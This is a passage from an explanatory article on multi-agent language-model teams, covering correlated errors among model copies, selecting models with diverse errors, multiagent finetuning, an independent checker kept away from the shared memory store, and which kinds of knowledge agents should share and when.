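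The study also assumes that a judge has no basis for choosing between the outputs of copies of one model. The independent judges called every comparison involving the three copies a tie, but the tasks were open-ended. On questions with a definite answer, repeated samples from one model differ enough for voting to help, as the rise from 67.0% to 74.7% in the debate study shows.

### Choosing the members

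One way to choose which models to mix is to test them at each job. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-MAS*, tested 27 models in five fields and at five jobs, such as planning, answering and evaluating. They then gave each job in existing agent systems to the model that had done it best. Across four systems, the average score was 2.3 to 5.7 points higher than when the best single model did every job. Combining an ordinary chat model with one trained for long reasoning gave larger gains, of 7 to 16 points.

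Part of that larger gain may come from avoiding breakdowns. When the reasoning model filled every role, it scored 0% on a mathematics competition in two of the systems but 27% and 40% in the other two, which suggests that it sometimes failed to produce output the system could use. Matching models to roles can also help without making the agents' errors more varied, since a better planner would improve the team's results even if it made the same kinds of errors as the other agents.

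Choosing which models to mix without measurements is risky. Ye and colleagues tried five arbitrary mixtures of models on mathematics problems. Three did slightly better than the best single-model team, one did slightly worse, and one scored 24.8%, far below all the others.

A more recent study selects models partly for their different errors. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) gives each possible team a score:

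$$z(\text{quality}) + 0.13\,z(\text{different errors}) + 0.05\,z(\text{different preferences})$$

The function $z$ puts the three terms on a common scale. The first is the members' average accuracy, the second is high when members fail on different questions, and the third is high when they spread their probabilities differently over the possible answers. The method chose teams of three from 11 small models for each of seven multiple-choice tests, then combined the members' answers with a trained formula.

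These teams averaged 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen by accuracy alone and 71.9% for random teams. Choosing for accuracy added 2.8 points, and choosing for different errors added another 0.8. The extra gain is modest but takes little extra work, because the same test answers show both accuracy and shared errors. The operator needs questions with known answers that resemble the real work. The study used up to 1,068 such questions per test to choose a team, and developers rarely have that many for their own tasks.

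Krogh and Vedelsby noted that a member of an ensemble can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight in the average is zero. Adding a model to a team can therefore increase the cost without improving the answer. Models also differ in price and in how they follow instructions, and they need separate maintenance.

### Training copies apart

An operator who can train models can also make copies of one model differ. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts with several identical copies that answer questions and debate them, and treats the majority's final answer as correct. Each copy that writes first answers is trained on those of its own answers that matched the majority's. Separate copies act as critics and are trained on examples of answers that improved or stayed correct during the debate. The process then repeats with the updated copies.

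Training the copies on separate data keeps them from converging on one way of reasoning. Subramaniam and colleagues report that the group keeps improving for more rounds of training than a single model trained on its own outputs. The tests used reasoning problems, so they provide little evidence about whether the copies learned different facts.

If most copies share a false belief, the majority's answer will be wrong, and every copy that gave it will train on the mistake. The copies may then reach the same wrong answer through more varied reasoning, which makes their agreement look more convincing. Training on separate documents would avoid this problem, but a false fact is much harder to remove from a model's weights than from a memory store. The operator also has to pay for training and for running several models.

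### A checker that cannot read the store

It takes less work to keep one agent away from the store and have it check the others' conclusions. This agent can catch errors that came from the store, such as an outdated speed, and assumptions that the other agents treat as settled. A checker that has never seen the note about the sample file has a reason to ask how much data the customer has.

Suppose a team answers 100 questions, the store contains a false entry on ten of them, and the team repeats all ten. A checker on a different model answers without the store and is right 90% of the time, whatever the store contains. It will contradict the team correctly on about nine of the ten false answers and raise false alarms on about nine of the other 90. Somebody then has to check the sources for about 18 questions instead of 100, and about half of those checks will find a real error.

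Now suppose the checker runs on the same model as the team, and five of the ten false entries came from that model's mistaken beliefs. The checker will repeat those five and catch four or five of the other five. It will also repeat errors in any documents that it and the team both read, which were the main source of false claims in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems whose agents run on related models, adds that a model may overrate reasoning in its own style. The explainer recommends that evaluators combine different methods, including human review, fixed rules and judges with different training. A program that reruns the benchmark isn't affected by a language model's false belief about PolarDB, though it can have bugs.

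The software should first give the checker only the question, because sending the planner's whole argument would also put the false figure in the checker's context. Once the checker has answered, the software can compare its answer with the planner's. The checker also needs a way to find the answer, such as access to original documents or permission to run tests. Without one, it can rely only on what its model learned in training.

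When the checker disagrees with the other agents, the team should look at the source instead of taking a vote, because nine agents that have read the same false entry would outvote the checker. Using a checker also loses some of the benefit of shared memory. The checker repeats work that others have done, and it will question decisions that the team made for good reasons it can't see.

### What the team still has to share

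Agents that know different things can't always work together. Suppose four agents write parts of a program that exchange dates, and each independently picks one of two date formats with equal probability. The chance that all four pick the same format is one in eight. Either format would work, so the agents gain nothing by choosing independently, and the team needs one decision that every agent reads.

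This suggests that agents should share the answer to a question when the team itself decides that answer. If the answer depends on something outside the team, such as the speed of a database, agents that can investigate should do so separately before they compare results.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | When to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Team decisions | The date format | At once |
| Assignments | Which agent is fixing which bug | At once |
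| Instructions from the user | The requirements, or a ban on sending refunds | At once, in the original wording |
| Estimates and test results | PolarDB's speed | After each agent has recorded its own |
| Possible solutions | Designs for the search page | After a first round of separate work |
| Facts that only one agent has | A fire has blocked the supply truck | Before the team decides |

The last row is why agents can't keep their knowledge separate for good. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example in which three agents each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and the team has to say whether the sum is odd. The agents need all three bits to know the answer, and any two bits together give no information about it. A vote without communication would be no better than a coin toss.

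Letting agents talk may not be enough for them to combine what they know. In the *PACE* experiment, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a four-option question. They did better than agents that voted without communicating, but still worse than random guessing. An operator who gives agents different knowledge therefore also has to make sure they share it.

Many entries mix knowledge the team should share at once with knowledge agents should first gather separately. For example, the entry "We use PolarDB because it handles 2,000 queries per second" contains a decision the coder needs and a measurement the tester should repeat without seeing the original result. A store with separate fields for the decision and its reasons could show both to the coder and only the decision to the tester. If the tester sees the figure, it may accept a faulty benchmark run because the result is close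 to 2,000.
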